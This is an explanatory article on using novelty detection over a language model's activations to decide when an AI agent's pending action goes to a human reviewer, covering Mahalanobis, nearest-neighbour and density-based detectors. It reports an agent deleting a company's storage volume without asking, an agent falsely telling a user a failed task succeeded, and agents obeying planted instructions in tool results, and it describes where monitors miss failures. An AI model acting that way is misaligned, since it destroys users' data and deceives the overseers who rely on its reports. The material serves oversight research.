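# Using novelty detection on model activations to send an AI agent's decisions to human reviewers

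## When an AI agent should hand a decision to a person

Novelty detection is one way to choose which of an AI agent's decisions a person should review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. While the agent works, a detector compares the underlying language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, with those from earlier, accepted work. If the two differ too much, the system holds back the pending action and passes it to a human reviewer, a step called escalation. Most of the direct evidence on such detectors comes from chatbot conversations, game-playing agents and robots, so applying it to the office and coding agents that companies now run requires some care.

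People could instead approve every step, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires by default. But newer users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. In Anthropic's wider traffic, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One reason Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Agents can also stop and ask for input on their own. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, though Anthropic concedes that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

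An AI agent can do serious damage when it acts without asking a person first. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, lost three months of reservations because of a coding agent. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment (a place for trying out changes) when it hit a credential mismatch, and it deleted an entire storage volume to get past the problem. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes the agent as saying afterwards, "I should have asked you first". A model's account of its own conduct is poor evidence of what went on inside it, but the company would have wanted the agent to ask. However, *Act or Escalate?* (2026) points out that an agent that always escalates never reduces the human workload it was meant to replace. The system therefore needs a rule for deciding when to escalate.

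### From a tool error to a human verdict

Suppose an office agent manages a user's to-do list. The user asks it to add "buy groceries" with a due date. The agent sends the request to the to-do software, which returns an error. In all the earlier work the developers have on record, this request succeeded. The model now drafts a cheerful reply telling the user that the task is on the list. This case is adapted from *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which studied monitors for chatbot conversations and classifies this kind of false report as deception. A missing grocery reminder is a small matter, but an agent could make the same false report about a payment or a backup.

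*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent follows. The surrounding software assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user. Each pass is one step, and a monitor could intervene at any step because the software can wait before acting on the model's output. In the grocery case, the software could wait after the second pass, when the error is in the prompt and the model has written the false reply but the software has not sent it.

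During that second pass, the model converted its prompt into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) and each token into a list of numbers. It then passed the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculated them. These intermediate numbers are the activations, and a monitor usually keeps only a small part of them. Feng and colleagues take the last layer's numbers at the last token, because the numbers at each position are computed only from the text up to that point, and the last position therefore covers the whole text. This gives one vector per step or per conversation, typically a few thousand numbers long.

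The developers have stored vectors of this kind from earlier work they were satisfied with, and these form the reference set. The detector computes a novelty score, a number that measures how much the new vector differs from the reference set, for instance by its distance from the average or from the closest stored vector. Someone has set a threshold in advance, perhaps so that only 1% of ordinary cases exceed it. Suppose the threshold is 90 and the grocery step scores 120. The software pauses the agent and shows a reviewer the request, the error and the draft reply. The reviewer rejects the draft and has the agent report the error. If the step had been harmless, the reviewer would have approved it, and the developers could have added its vector to the reference set so that similar steps would pass.

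Situations like those in the reference set are called in-distribution, and other situations are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes OOD detection as identifying inputs, tasks or scenarios that deviate significantly from a model's training distribution "or expected operational domain". For agents, the operational domain matters more. A large language model has been trained on text about many software errors, so a failed call is hardly new to the model, but it can still be unlike anything in this agent's recorded work. Feng and colleagues accept that some of their test cases are familiar from the models' initial training. They argue that a monitor learns which behaviour is acceptable from the later, much narrower stage of training, and that this stage should define what counts as familiar.

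It also matters which model's activations the detector reads. In Feng and colleagues' tests, they came from a separate monitoring model that read the assistant's finished conversations, so there was no live action to pause. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) reads the acting agent's own activations, which takes little extra computing because the agent has to produce them anyway. Gao points out that these activations are a fixed function of the text the model has processed, so an ideal observer with all of that text would gain nothing from them. The practical reason to use them is that a small detector may find in activations what it could extract from raw text only with far more data or computing.

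### Hits and false alarms

In a hypothetical example, reviewers go back over 1,000 steps, mark the ones they would have wanted to stop, and compare their judgments with the detector's alarms. The counts are made up.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad steps | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Acceptable steps | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable cases that raise an alarm, here 49 out of 980, or 5% per step. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that raise one, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Accuracy would be misleading because a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct on 98% of these steps. An FPR is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per step or per task. A task with many steps has many chances of a false alarm, so 5% per step is much worse than 5% per task.

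Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the detector catch more bad steps but also interrupt more acceptable ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad step scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. If two bad steps score 80 and 95 and three acceptable ones score 60, 70 and 90, the bad step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

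A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform badly at the threshold an operator uses. Gao monitored an agent that had just read a tool result containing planted malicious instructions, and used its activations to predict whether it would obey them, with an AUROC of 0.92. Gao then set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, counted per test case with ten attempts at each, and the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. An operator has to choose one threshold, whereas AUROC averages performance over all of them, including those that would produce more alarms than reviewers could handle.

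### What to ask of a monitor

Gao's monitor was a supervised probe rather than a novelty detector. A supervised probe is a small classifier that learns from activations labelled with the event to be predicted, so an operator who wants to predict failures needs recorded failures to train it. A guard model is a separate classifier, often itself a language model, trained on labelled conversations to distinguish safe from unsafe ones. Feng and colleagues phrase the question for a novelty detector as "is this something I've seen before?", and answering it takes only a record of ordinary behaviour.

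The difference might matter in the grocery case. Tool calls in Feng and colleagues' training data always succeed and are labeled "safe", so a guard model can easily learn that tool calls are safe in general and let the false reply through. A supervised probe would need earlier examples of the agent misreporting an error, and we assume there are none. The novelty detector needs only a reference set without errors.

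The basic argument for novelty detection is that it requires no examples of the failure, so it might catch failures that nobody foresaw. Training on more varied examples of failure also helps, but not dependably enough to make a check for the unforeseen redundant. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on this problem in image recognition, gives the standard explanation that no training set can cover the infinitely many possible unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues tested how much varied examples help by training guard models on six of their seven types of failure and testing them on the seventh. For hidden tool use and for scheming, the broad training caught many more cases than a set of guard models that had each seen just one extra type, even when the whole set's catches were pooled. For most of the other types, it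 made little difference.

The argument shows only that a novelty detector could catch such failures. On conversations like the grocery example, where the assistant covers up a failed or missing tool, one of Feng and colleagues' guard models had a recall of 0.6% at a false positive rate of 1% per conversation. Adding an activation-based novelty detector raised recall to 2.7%, so the method barely works so far on the kind of failure that best illustrates it. A novelty detector also does not measure harm. It will flag a customer who writes in an unexpected language as readily as a cover-up, though Feng and colleagues think such false alarms may be acceptable where the failures are catastrophic.

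### Earlier detectors and agents that ask for help

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They worked mainly with classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible label, and used the highest of those probabilities as a measure of familiarity. Unfamiliar inputs tended to get lower values than familiar ones, but the values were unreliable at face value, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave pure random noise an average top probability of 91%. For a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the method distinguished familiar pictures from unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The 2017 paper improved the method, cutting the share of unfamiliar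 images wrongly accepted as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3% while still accepting 95% of the familiar ones. Both methods use the network's output, and methods that measure distances between activations came a little later.

Robotics researchers had developed the pause-and-ask part in a different way. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2014) taught an agent to drive in a simulator by having a person demonstrate what to do. The agent stopped and requested a demonstration whenever its current state was too far from every state the teacher had already covered. It added each demonstration to its stored examples, so its requests became less frequent. The detector used a description of the agent's surroundings because there was no large network to examine. Chernova and Veloso also separated unfamiliar states from ambiguous ones, in which similar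 past situations had called for different actions. They did not rely on the classifier's confidence alone because, if the known examples form a ring, many classifiers will be most confident in the empty middle, far from any example.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested different triggers for when an agent should ask for help, including a novelty detector on the agent's activations. The agent learned a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level, then played levels in which the coin could be anywhere. It tended to run past the coin in these new levels. The agent could call on a second agent, which had been trained on the changed levels and stood in for a human supervisor. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the problem to 19 simulated environments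 and penalized the agent for every step on which the expert took over. It tested several families of triggers, including novelty detection, and no single method performed best in every environment.

### The assumption underneath

All of this work assumes, as Hendrycks and Gimpel state in their opening lines, that classifiers tend to fail when their inputs differ from their training data. Reviewing an agent this way requires the more specific assumption that its failures, whether honest mistakes or misaligned conduct, are concentrated in the steps that look unfamiliar. This holds in the table of 1,000 steps, where about 20% of the steps with an alarm are bad, compared with less than 1% of the rest. If novelty were unrelated to failure, recall would equal the FPR, and the detector would do no better than random selection, catching 5% of the bad steps by interrupting 5% of the good ones.

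In *Act or Escalate?*, the agent hands a decision to a person when its estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold. Where that threshold should lie depends on how harmful an error would be compared with taking up a person's time. A novelty score doesn't estimate the chance of being right, so it can replace that estimate only to the extent that the agent is more likely to be wrong when its activations are more novel.

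It is reasonable to expect unusual activations to accompany some of the decisions that a person should review, because developers check and correct a model's behaviour only in the situations they think of. But models also make mistakes on familiar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks mislabelled about 5% of test images from one standard collection and 21% from a harder one, though all of these images came from the same source as the training images. For this reason, they treat predicting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate problems. An unfamiliar detail can also fail to register in the activations, which Trinh and colleagues suspect happened with the coin. In the PocketOS case, the agent encountered a credential mismatch, which is common in software work. No published account gives the agent's activations when it chose to delete the volume, so we don't know whether they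 would have looked unusual.

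## Measuring distance from normal activations with a fitted Gaussian

A popular way to compute a novelty score is to fit a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to many dimensions, to the reference set and measure each new vector's Mahalanobis distance from the centre. This rescales ordinary distance by how much the reference data vary in each direction, so a small move where they hardly vary can count for more than a large move where they vary a lot. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, translation systems and chatbots that sort requests into categories, so there is little evidence of how well it works with agents.

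### Choosing which activations to read

Before computing any distance, an operator has to choose a model, a layer, a position in the text and a reference set. If the detector uses activations from a separate model rather than the agent's own, that model's training matters. Feng and colleagues compared a plain pretrained language model with the same model after they had trained it as a guard, and the guard's activations worked better. They suggest this is because the guard's verdict comes from its last token, so training concentrates safety information at that position. They also note that a model can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training. For example, a guard that has learned only to separate harmless answers from harmful ones may produce almost the same activations for a true report and a false one.

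Most detectors for text use the last layer's activations, largely by convention. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) compared layers in text classifiers on more than 180 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The last layer was rarely the best, and the best layer varied with the kind of unfamiliar text. Anyone monitoring for unforeseen failures has no examples of them to test on, and so can't find the right layer by trial.

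Each layer also produces a vector for every token, but the detector needs a single vector. Feng and colleagues use the last token's vector. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which describes a guard for software built on language models, averages over all tokens in the second-to-last layer. In the grocery case, the error message is only a few words in a long prompt, so it would barely change an average over the whole prompt. The last token's vector could reflect the error strongly, but it isn't guaranteed to.

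Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied models that summarise or translate. They averaged a model's activations separately over the text it read and the text it wrote. Distances computed from the output worked better for summaries, while those from the input worked better for translations. One possible reason they give is that bad summaries, which may repeat themselves or miss the subject, look very unlike good ones. An agent's detector could also measure separate distances for what the agent has just read and what it is about to do.

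The reference set defines what counts as normal. Feng and colleagues fit their Gaussian to safe conversations only. *AdaptiveGuard* also includes unsafe prompts, so a well-known type of attack counts as familiar and only the guard's ordinary verdict can catch it. For escalation, the reference set should contain only acceptable steps, unless another monitor reliably handles the known bad ones. Ren and colleagues fitted their output Gaussian to the reference summaries and translations in their training data instead of the model's own attempts, so "normal" meant good work rather than the model's usual work. If an operator builds the reference set from everything an agent does, any mistakes that nobody noticed will also count as normal.

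### Computing the distance

With those choices made, the procedure is short:

1. Run the model over n accepted steps and store one vector for each, h₁ to hₙ.
2. Average the vectors to get the mean, μ.
3. Average the products (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ over all the vectors to get the covariance matrix, Σ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and its other entries record which numbers tend to rise and fall together.
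4. Regularise Σ, which means adjusting it so that it has a stable inverse.
5. For each new vector h, compute d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ), and escalate if the result exceeds the threshold.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the reference data have mean (0, 0), variances 4 and 0.25 (standard deviations 2 and 0.5), and no correlation. A new vector at (3, 0) has d² = 3²/4 = 2.25, so d = 1.5. One at (0, 1.5) has d² = 1.5²/0.25 = 9, so d = 3. The second vector is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance but twice as far in Mahalanobis distance, because reference vectors are rarely that far from the mean in that direction. A threshold of 4 on d², or 2 on d, would flag (0, 1.5) but not (3, 0).

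Real activations are correlated, so the calculation uses the eigenvectors of Σ, also known as principal components, as axes, because the reference data are uncorrelated along them. If λ is the variance of the reference data along one of these axes and l is how far the new vector lies from the mean along it, then d² is the sum of l²/λ over all the axes. *ReMaD* (2026) describes the same operation as whitening the data, which means rotating and rescaling them until every direction has a variance of one, and then taking the ordinary distance.

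The distance also has a reading as a probability. If p(h) is the density of the fitted Gaussian at h, and D is the number of dimensions, then

−log p(h) = ½d² + ½ log|Σ| + (D/2) log 2π.

Only the first term depends on h, so ranking vectors by distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the fitted Gaussian. In the two-dimensional example, the density at (3, 0) is about 29 times the density at (0, 1.5). These densities describe the agent's activations only if the activations are roughly Gaussian.

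The score means little on its own. For Gaussian data, each direction adds 1 to d² on average, so a vector of 3,600 numbers typically has a distance of about √3,600 = 60 even when nothing is wrong. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using ordinary steps, which should be left out of the fitting because a Gaussian always fits its own data slightly better than new data.

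### Estimating the covariance from too little data

The fourth step is necessary because a covariance matrix has many entries to estimate. A set of n reference vectors can vary in at most n − 1 directions. If an operator has recorded 1,000 steps, with 3,600 numbers per vector, the estimated variance is zero in at least 2,601 directions. Σ then has no inverse, and the formula would divide by zero.

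Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much this matters. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort requests to a voice assistant into categories, using five examples of each. When they estimated the covariance from 60 vectors of 768 numbers each, the detector recognised requests outside the categories with an AUROC of 0.85. With the same model and about 30,000 vectors, the AUROC rose to 0.99, so the activations already contained the necessary information. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 vectors, even though 400 is still too few to give an invertible covariance matrix.

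Since operators may not have the extra data, Talur and colleagues recommend shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a much simpler matrix:

Σ′ = (1 − α)Σ + αvI.

Here v is the average variance across all directions, I is the identity matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Every direction then has some variance, so the inverse exists. On a task with just three categories, and so only 15 vectors, shrinkage with α = 0.1 raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.95. With 1,500 vectors it made no difference. Ledoit and Wolf's related method, which chooses α from the data, performed almost identically here, as did ignoring all correlations and keeping only the variances. A few thousand recorded agent steps may amount to fewer independent samples, because consecutive steps in one task share most of their text and probably have similar activations.

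Shrinkage makes the detector less sensitive in the directions where the reference data vary least. In the two-dimensional example with α = 0.1, the variances become 3.81 and 0.44. The distance of (0, 1.5) falls from 3 to 2.27, while that of (3, 0) barely changes. This is sensible if the small variance was partly due to having few samples, but if it was real, the detector is less able to flag an unusual step.

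An alternative is to keep only the principal components with the largest variances. *ReMaD* does this on the grounds that directions with very small variance are mostly noise, which dividing by the variance would magnify. Other implementations use a pseudo-inverse, which skips the directions with zero variance. According to *Igeood* (2022), the best-known version of the method often needs one. With both approaches, if a new step moves the activations in a direction in which no reference step moved, that movement adds nothing to the score, even though it is novel. Shrinkage would count it heavily, so shrinkage seems the safer default for catching unforeseen failures, though it makes the score noisier.

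### Several kinds of normal work

A single Gaussian has one centre, but an agent usually does more than one kind of work. Suppose half of its recorded steps deal with email and half with code. Along one direction, the email steps centre on −5 and the code steps on 5, each with a variance of 1. The Gaussian fitted to all of them has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. A new step at 0 gets a distance of 0 along this direction, although it is five standard deviations from the centre of either group. A typical email step gets a distance of about 1. Chernova and Veloso's warning about known examples that form a ring applies here too.

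Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this problem in image classifiers by giving each class its own mean, μ_c. They scored a new image by its distance to the closest one:

d² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The classes share one covariance matrix, which measures how images vary around the mean of their own class. In the email example, the shared variance is 1 and the step at 0 has a distance of 5.

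Lee and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect this to work. If the activations in each class are Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class, then the probability of each class given h has the form that a standard classifier computes in its final layer. This makes the assumption plausible for a trained classifier but doesn't prove it, because a classifier can have that final layer however its activations are distributed.

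The early results were good, but they depended on more than the distance alone. Lee and colleagues used a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object and tested whether their method could detect pictures of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar photographs, the distance at the last layer detected 55% of the house numbers, compared with 87% for the 2017 refinement of Hendrycks and Gimpel's method. Adding scores from other layers raised Lee and colleagues' figure to 91%, and slightly altering each image before scoring it raised it to 92%. Doing both raised it to 96%.

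In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) applied the class-based distance to a version of RoBERTa that sorted requests into 150 categories. It detected requests outside the categories with an AUROC of 0.98. They attribute this to training, which had gathered each category's requests into a tight cluster far from the others. One category covered sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" as familiar. For an agent with access to someone's phone, the difference between sending a message and reading one could matter a great deal.

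Text generation has no such categories to provide the means. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) point out in *RAINPROOF* that one would have to fit a Gaussian per token or find some other kind of class. To test whether a single Gaussian would be enough, they plotted activations from the part of translation models that reads the source sentence, using the two main directions of variation. The sentences formed several clusters, not the single cloud around one mean that a single Gaussian assumes.

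These plots show that the assumption is false for those models, but they don't measure how much this harms detection. Ren and colleagues' work on summaries suggests that a single Gaussian is often good enough when the unfamiliar text is very different. They trained their summariser on BBC articles, and the plain distance on its input separated BBC articles from informal Reddit stories with an AUROC of 0.97. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are much closer to the BBC's, the AUROC was only 0.65. Many of an agent's failures will probably be more like the second case, because the agent will be using familiar tools on an ordinary request and only one thing will have gone wrong.

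An agent's records usually show which tool each step called, so an operator could fit one mean per tool or per type of task. None of these studies tried this. Sharing one covariance matrix across these groups would assume that coding steps vary in the same way as email steps. Estimating a separate matrix for each group would worsen the shortage of data, because each estimate would use only that group's vectors. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) favours letting the covariance differ between groups while still drawing on what they have in common.

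### Variation that has nothing to do with the failure

Rescaling stops one highly variable direction from dominating the distance, but it does not help when thousands of irrelevant directions each contribute a little. With 3,600 Gaussian dimensions, d² for ordinary vectors averages 3,600 and has a standard deviation of about 85. A failure that shifts the activations by five standard deviations in a single direction would be obvious to anyone looking at that direction, but it adds only about 25 to d², well within the normal fluctuation.

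*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in an image classifier. The task was to tell photographs of ten unfamiliar kinds of object apart from photographs of the 100 kinds the classifier had learned. The unfamiliar images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance but looked just like familiar ones in all the others. Added together, the contributions from those other directions obscured the difference, and the AUROC was 0.75.

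Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance that measures how unusual the vector is in general. They fit a background Gaussian to all the training images without regard to class, and compute

relative score = d²(class) − d².

Directions that separate the classes vary more in the background than within a class, so they still affect the distance after the subtraction. Other directions vary about equally in both, so their contributions mostly cancel. In this experiment the AUROC rose to 0.81. The gain was larger for BERT, an early language model, when it had not been trained on the task. Its AUROC for detecting requests outside 150 known categories rose from 0.75 to 0.92. After training on the task, the plain distance reached 0.98 and the relative distance added nothing, presumably because training had removed most of the irrelevant variation. An agent built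 on a general-purpose model may be closer to the untrained case, since its activations are used for every kind of task.

Ren and colleagues adapted the idea to text generation in 2022 by fitting the background to a large collection of ordinary web text, which requires neither categories nor examples of failure. A positive score then means that a text is more like general web text than like the model's own domain. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the relative distance raised the AUROC on the input from 0.65 to 0.83. For a translation model given legal texts, it lowered the AUROC from 0.51, which is no better than guessing, to 0.39. Every method they tried had trouble with the legal texts, possibly because these shared an unusually large part of their vocabulary with the training data.

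The subtraction can also hide extreme outliers. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the background has the same mean but a variance of 4 in both directions. The relative score of (0, 1.5) is then 9 − 0.56 = 8.44, and that of (3, 0) is zero. But (30, 0) also scores zero, although it is 15 standard deviations from the shared mean. An operator who uses the relative distance to catch subtle departures would benefit from also keeping the plain distance to catch extreme ones.

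Large variation in the reference set can also hide a failure, because the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to movement in directions where the reference activations vary more. When Feng and colleagues plotted a guard model's activations, ordinary conversations lay mostly along a single line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Flattering and manipulative answers fell along the same line. Adding the Mahalanobis distance improved the guard's recall proportionally less on these answers than on insecure code and false reports about tools, which lay further from the line. Most of the insecure code and false reports still went undetected.

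*Mahalanobis++* (2025) examined why the method works well with some image models and badly with others of similar accuracy. In one comparison, the false positive rate was 58% for one model and 31% for another. Much of the problem was that the lengths of the activation vectors varied in a way that contradicts the Gaussian assumption, which distorted the scores. The paper proposes rescaling every vector to the same length before fitting the Gaussian. Rescaling takes little compute, so it is practical to try on a language model, but it would discard any sign of failure in the length itself.

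### Combining several layers

If nobody can tell in advance which layer will reveal a failure, a detector can score all of them. Lee and colleagues fitted separate Gaussians at each layer of their image classifiers and took a weighted sum of the scores. They learned the weights from a validation set of familiar and unfamiliar examples. An operator guarding against unforeseen failures has no such unfamiliar examples, but Lee and colleagues report that the method also performed well when they tuned it without any.

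*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* avoids the problem by treating the scores from all the layers as a new, much shorter vector. It compares this vector with those of the reference examples using an isolation forest, which measures how easily a few random splits separate one point from the rest. A step might then stand out because of its pattern of scores across layers, even if no single score is extreme. With Mahalanobis distances, this raised the average AUROC from 0.92 for the last layer alone to 0.94. Averaging the distances instead lowered it to 0.74, perhaps because their scales differ between layers. The best combination in the study measured how closely each new text matched the most similar stored example at each layer, instead of using a Gaussian there. Combining those scores across layers raised the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99.

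## Nearest-neighbour and density-based detectors

A detector can store the reference vectors themselves, rather than only their mean and covariance matrix, and measure how far a new vector lies from the most similar ones. Alternatively, it can fit a more flexible distribution than a single Gaussian. Neither approach assumes that normal activations form one cluster, but both make other assumptions. Most of the evidence again comes from image and text classifiers.

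### Distance to the closest stored examples

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, turned to nearest neighbours after a statistical test showed that the activations within each class of their image classifier were not Gaussian. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide each reference vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1, and store the results.
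2. Divide the new vector by its length in the same way.
3. Compute the ordinary distance from the new vector to every stored vector.
4. Take the k-th smallest of these distances as the novelty score.
5. Escalate if the score exceeds the threshold.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set the threshold from the reference set alone. The operator computes each stored vector's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and sets the threshold at the value that only, say, 1% of them exceed. The neighbour search has to exclude the vector itself, which would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour. For an agent, it should probably also exclude other steps from the same task, because they are similar enough to make the threshold too low, and the detector would then flag ordinary new tasks.

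Sun and colleagues' detector worked much better when it divided each vector by its length. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted was 61 percentage points higher without this step. Familiar images tended to produce longer vectors, which were far apart even when they pointed in similar directions.

A nearest-neighbour detector can give a high score to a step that a single Gaussian treats as normal. Suppose eight reference steps lie along a line at −5.2, −5.1, −4.9, −4.8, 4.8, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.2, with email work on the left and coding on the right. (This example skips the division by length, which would turn every number on a line into 1 or −1.) A single Gaussian again gives a new step at 0 a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the most normal score possible. But the two nearest reference steps are both 4.8 away, so the new step scores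 4.8 with k = 1 or k = 2, while no reference step scores more than 0.3.

With k = 4, the method fails. Each cluster has only four steps, so the fourth-nearest neighbour of any reference step is in the other cluster, at least 9.6 away. The new step's fourth-nearest neighbour is only 4.9 away, so the new step looks more normal than every reference step. k should therefore be smaller than the number of recorded examples of the rarest legitimate task.

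If k is very small, a few unnoticed mistakes in the reference set can make similar mistakes look familiar. One is enough when k = 1, while it takes ten when k = 10. Likewise, adding one reviewer-approved step to the reference set prevents similar alarms if k is 1, but not if k is 10. Sun and colleagues used validation data to choose k, settling on 50 for a set of 50,000 images and 1,000 for a set of about a million.

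Storing a million steps of 3,600 numbers each takes 14.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, whereas a Gaussian needs about 52 megabytes regardless of the number of steps. An exact search also compares each new vector with every stored one, but it is still fast enough for an agent whose steps take seconds. In Sun and colleagues' largest test, the search added about 3 milliseconds per image. Keeping a random 1% of the stored vectors worked almost as well: the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted rose from 38.5% to 39.2%. However, their data had about 1,000 images of every class, so around ten of each remained. An agent's records are probably less balanced, and a random 1% could leave out a rare but legitimate task, which would then raise an alarm each time the agent did it.

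For a network that recognises ten kinds of object, nearest neighbours wrongly accepted an average of 29% of unfamiliar images, and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 38%. The better method depended on the type of image. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of house-number images, compared with 28% for nearest neighbours, but 84% of scene photographs, compared with 48%. An operator who doesn't know what the failures will look like can't tell from these results which method to prefer.

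### Adjusting for uneven density

A distance that is unusual in one part of the reference set can be ordinary in another. Suppose recorded email steps lie 0.1 apart and coding steps 2 apart. One new step is 1 away from the nearest email step, and another is 1 away from the nearest coding step. With k = 1, nearest-neighbour scoring gives both a score of 1, although only the first is unusually far from its nearest neighbour.

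The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around a new vector with the density around its neighbours. It defines the local density at a as

lrd(a) = 1 / (average over a's k nearest neighbours b of max(r(b), ‖a − b‖)),

where r(b) is the distance from b to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The maximum stops very small distances from producing enormous densities. The novelty score is then

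LOF(a) = (average of lrd(b) over the same neighbours) / lrd(a).

A value near 1 means that a is about as isolated as its neighbours. In the example, the step near the email work scores 10 and the step near the coding work scores 1.

The correction lets a failure pass if it lies near a sparse group of reference steps, and the group may be sparse only because the developers recorded little of that work. In Sun and colleagues' tests, LOF wrongly accepted 40% of unfamiliar images, compared with 11% for plain nearest neighbours. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found that, on language models trained to answer wrongly on cue, LOF and the Mahalanobis distance mostly succeeded and failed in the same cases.

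### Fitting a distribution

Density-based detectors fit a probability distribution p to the reference vectors and usually take −log p(h) as the novelty score of a new vector h. The simplest extension of a single Gaussian is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussians:

p(h) = Σ w_c N(h; μ_c, Σ_c).

Fitting a Gaussian mixture means estimating a weight w_c, a mean μ_c and a covariance Σ_c for each component. In the two-cluster example, a mixture of two Gaussians would centre one at −5 and the other at 5, leaving almost no density at 0. The operator has to choose the number of components.

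Kernel density estimation places a small bump K of width b on every reference vector and averages them:

p(h) = (1/n) Σ K_b(h − h_i).

The only setting to choose in a kernel estimate is its width. The estimate in effect counts the reference vectors within a fixed distance of the new vector, while nearest-neighbour scoring measures the distance needed to reach a fixed number of them. A good width is hard to find in thousands of dimensions. If it is too small, every new vector has a density near zero, and if it is too large, separate clusters merge.

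A normalizing flow is a neural network f whose calculation can also run backwards. Training adjusts f until it turns the reference vectors into something like a sample from a standard Gaussian. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, give the resulting density as

log p(h) = log N(f(h)) + log |det ∂f/∂h|.

The first term is the log density of the transformed vector under the standard Gaussian. The second term measures how much f stretches the space around h. Where f stretches a lot, the original vectors are packed more tightly than the transformed ones, so their density is higher.

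Autoencoders score novelty by reconstruction error instead of probability. An autoencoder g compresses each vector h into a much shorter one and then tries to rebuild h. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the score as the squared error, ‖h − g(h)‖². Training minimises this error on the reference set, in the hope that the network learns to rebuild only the patterns found there. If the compressed vector is too long, the network can also rebuild vectors from failures, and if it is too short, the network rebuilds vectors from ordinary steps badly.

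Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) trains a network φ to map the reference vectors close to a fixed centre c, and the novelty score is ‖φ(h) − c‖². One version also fits a radius to find the smallest sphere that holds most of the normal data. The network could meet its training goal by mapping every input to c, so it needs a safeguard against this. Trinh and colleagues used Deep SVDD on their game-playing agent's activations. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) connects the method to flows. If a flow stretches space by the same factor everywhere, the determinant is constant, so ranking vectors by improbability is the same as ranking them by the distance of f(h) from the origin.

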